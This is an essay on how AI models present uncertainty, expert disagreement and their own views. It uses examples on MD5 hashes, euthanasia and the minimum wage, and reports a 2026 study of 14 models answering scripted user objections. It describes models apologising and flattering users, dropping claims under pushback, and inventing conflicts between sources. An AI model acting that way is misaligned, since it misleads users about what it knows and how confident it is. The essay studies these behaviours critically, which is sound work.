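A poor answer says that sources disagree about a date when the model just doesn't know it. This suggests that the model has looked at several sources, and the user may try to resolve a conflict that doesn't exist. Users can test such an answer by asking for two sources that differ and checking that both exist, since a model that invents a conflict may also invent the sources. If two real records give different dates, the model should name both and explain which seems more reliable.

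OpenAI's 2025 rules include a similar case. An MD5 hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may remember it and should give it. The hash of "gremlin" is much rarer, so in the approved reply the model says it isn't sure and recommends a tool that can calculate it, with no need to mention what other people think.

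### A moral question

A user might ask whether euthanasia should be legal. A poor answer would be:

> "Some say that it carries risks, but many people feel that no compassionate society would force the dying to suffer."

A better one would be:

> "People disagree about this largely because they weigh values differently. Supporters emphasise relief from suffering and a dying person's right to choose. Opponents believe that doctors should never kill, or fear that ill and disabled people would feel pressure to die. Evidence from countries where euthanasia is legal, such as the Netherlands, can help show how well safeguards work, but it can't show how much risk is acceptable. I'd rather not take a side on the moral question, but I can help you work through the arguments."

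The poor answer is an argument for legalisation presented as a report of what "some say" and "many people feel". It describes one side's reasons vividly and the other's in three words. One test is to swap the treatment of the two sides: "Some say that it relieves suffering, but many people feel that no decent society would let doctors kill their patients." Most readers would recognise this as an argument against euthanasia, and the original is just as one-sided.

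Phrases like these can also make a factual question seem like a matter of opinion. In the answer OpenAI approved in 2025 about whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, opponents suggest that higher taxes could discourage investment and lead rich people and companies to move their wealth abroad. Economists can measure both effects, but the answer doesn't mention how large they are or how good the evidence is. A user would learn which arguments people make but very little about which are right.

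### What models do when users object

A model may include all the right parts in its first answer, then drop them when the user objects. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 210 questions in seven fields, including health, law, politics and science. The questions called for facts, explanations or advice. After each answer, a scripted user objected, for example by calling the answer baseless or completely false. The researchers collected 32,340 replies from 14 models.

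The models kept their original claim in 65% of the replies, but in 85% they also apologised, praised the user or otherwise signalled agreement. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and the models kept their claim in 59% of these, compared with 68% of the rest. An apology was therefore a poor sign that the model had changed its answer. A user who reads "You're right, I apologise" may mistake the model's politeness for lower confidence.

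The models also often referred users to someone else, such as a doctor or lawyer. They did this in 28% of replies about advice, but only 6% of those about facts and 3% of those about explanations. The share reached 57% for health advice and 49% for legal advice. It was much lower for politics and religion, which can matter just as much but have no single recognised profession to consult.

Referring someone to a doctor is often right, because a doctor can examine them. But a user told to "ask your doctor" can't tell whether the model is unsure, doctors disagree, or the model recommends a doctor whenever health comes up. "A blood test could show whether you need this, and your doctor can order one" is more informative, because it identifies what the model doesn't know. Alnasser and colleagues did not judge which of the referrals were appropriate.

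When users said "You're not qualified to advise on this" or something similar, the models kept their advice 6.7 percentage points less often than usual, and Qwen 2.5 72B kept its advice 26 points less often. Such a remark may be a fair point about whether to rely on a model, but it isn't evidence that the advice is wrong. When users instead questioned the grounds for the advice, the models kept it 9.4 points more often than usual.

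The replies also often gave little support for their claims. About 56% gave reasoning, but only 12% cited a named source. The citation rate varied greatly between models, and Grok 4.1 cited a named source in roughly 62% of its replies.

The researchers estimated that about 96% of the original factual answers were right, so keeping them was usually the correct response. Nobody checked whether the original advice and explanations were right. Another language model labelled the replies, and it agreed with a human expert 91% of the time on referrals but only 71% of the time on whether the claim had changed. The models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, have successors that may behave differently.

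### Should a model give its own view?

The most serious objection to including the model's credence is that one company's model could sway millions of people in the same direction. Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question, and each is independently right 60% of the time. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all instead adopt the answer of a model that is right 80% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 80% of the time because everyone makes the same mistakes.

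This loss comes from people copying the model's answer. A model can reduce it by explaining why experts disagree, so that users can judge the evidence themselves and sometimes reach a different conclusion. It is uncertain how many users would do this, and many people ask a model because they don't want to study the evidence.

Even if a model withholds its view, that view still influences which arguments the model includes and how much space it gives them. OpenAI makes a related point in its 2025 rules, which describe refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a form of agenda. If the model states its view openly, users can at least discount it.

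Users also need to know whose view they are getting. Under the same rules, a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models may instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not realise this. OpenAI promises more for its own products, such as ChatGPT. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it commits never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity.

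The objection is strongest for moral and political questions. A model has no record of correct moral answers to justify its influence, and a society may have good reason to want its citizens to settle such questions among themselves. Openly declining to give its own view is a reasonable default. On factual questions, silence does more harm. A patient who never learns that a drug probably doesn't work may take it and suffer the side effects.

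Another objection is that the model's credence may be badly calibrated. Many models' stated confidence has been a poor guide to their accuracy, and OpenAI lists expressing calibrated uncertainty among the behaviours that may need their own training methods. If tests show that a model's credences on similar questions are uninformative, it should leave them out and say that it can't add anything reliable to the experts' views.

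Saying "experts disagree" doesn't avoid the problem, though, because models are often wrong about how expert opinion divides too. A user can at least check a claim about experts against a survey, if the model names one.

How much poor calibration matters depends on the decision. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time. The migraine patient should take the drug at either figure, since both are well above the 29% threshold. But trusting the 90% figure would be a serious mistake for a patient considering an operation that is worthwhile only above 80%.

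### Fuller answers are longer

Users often want short answers, and developers have been trying to provide them. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an October update that made GPT-6's replies more concise for ChatGPT users on the free and cheapest paid plans. In March, OpenAI announced a model that would use fewer unnecessary caveats.

The full answer about the minimum wage is about 120 words long. A model could instead give an answer about a fifth as long: "Economists are about evenly split. I think a small increase probably eliminates few jobs, but a large one in a low-wage area might eliminate more." This still includes the disagreement, the model's view and one thing the answer depends on, but it leaves out the panel's figures, the basis for the model's view and the research that could settle the question.

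What to cut should depend on what the user is doing. OpenAI's rule of thumb, to express uncertainty when it would affect the user's behaviour, also works for the other parts of the answer. A café owner planning next year's staffing needs the point about large increases more than the panel's percentages, while a student writing about economists' opinions needs the percentages and their date. Either can ask for more detail, but only if the short answer makes clear that experts disagree.
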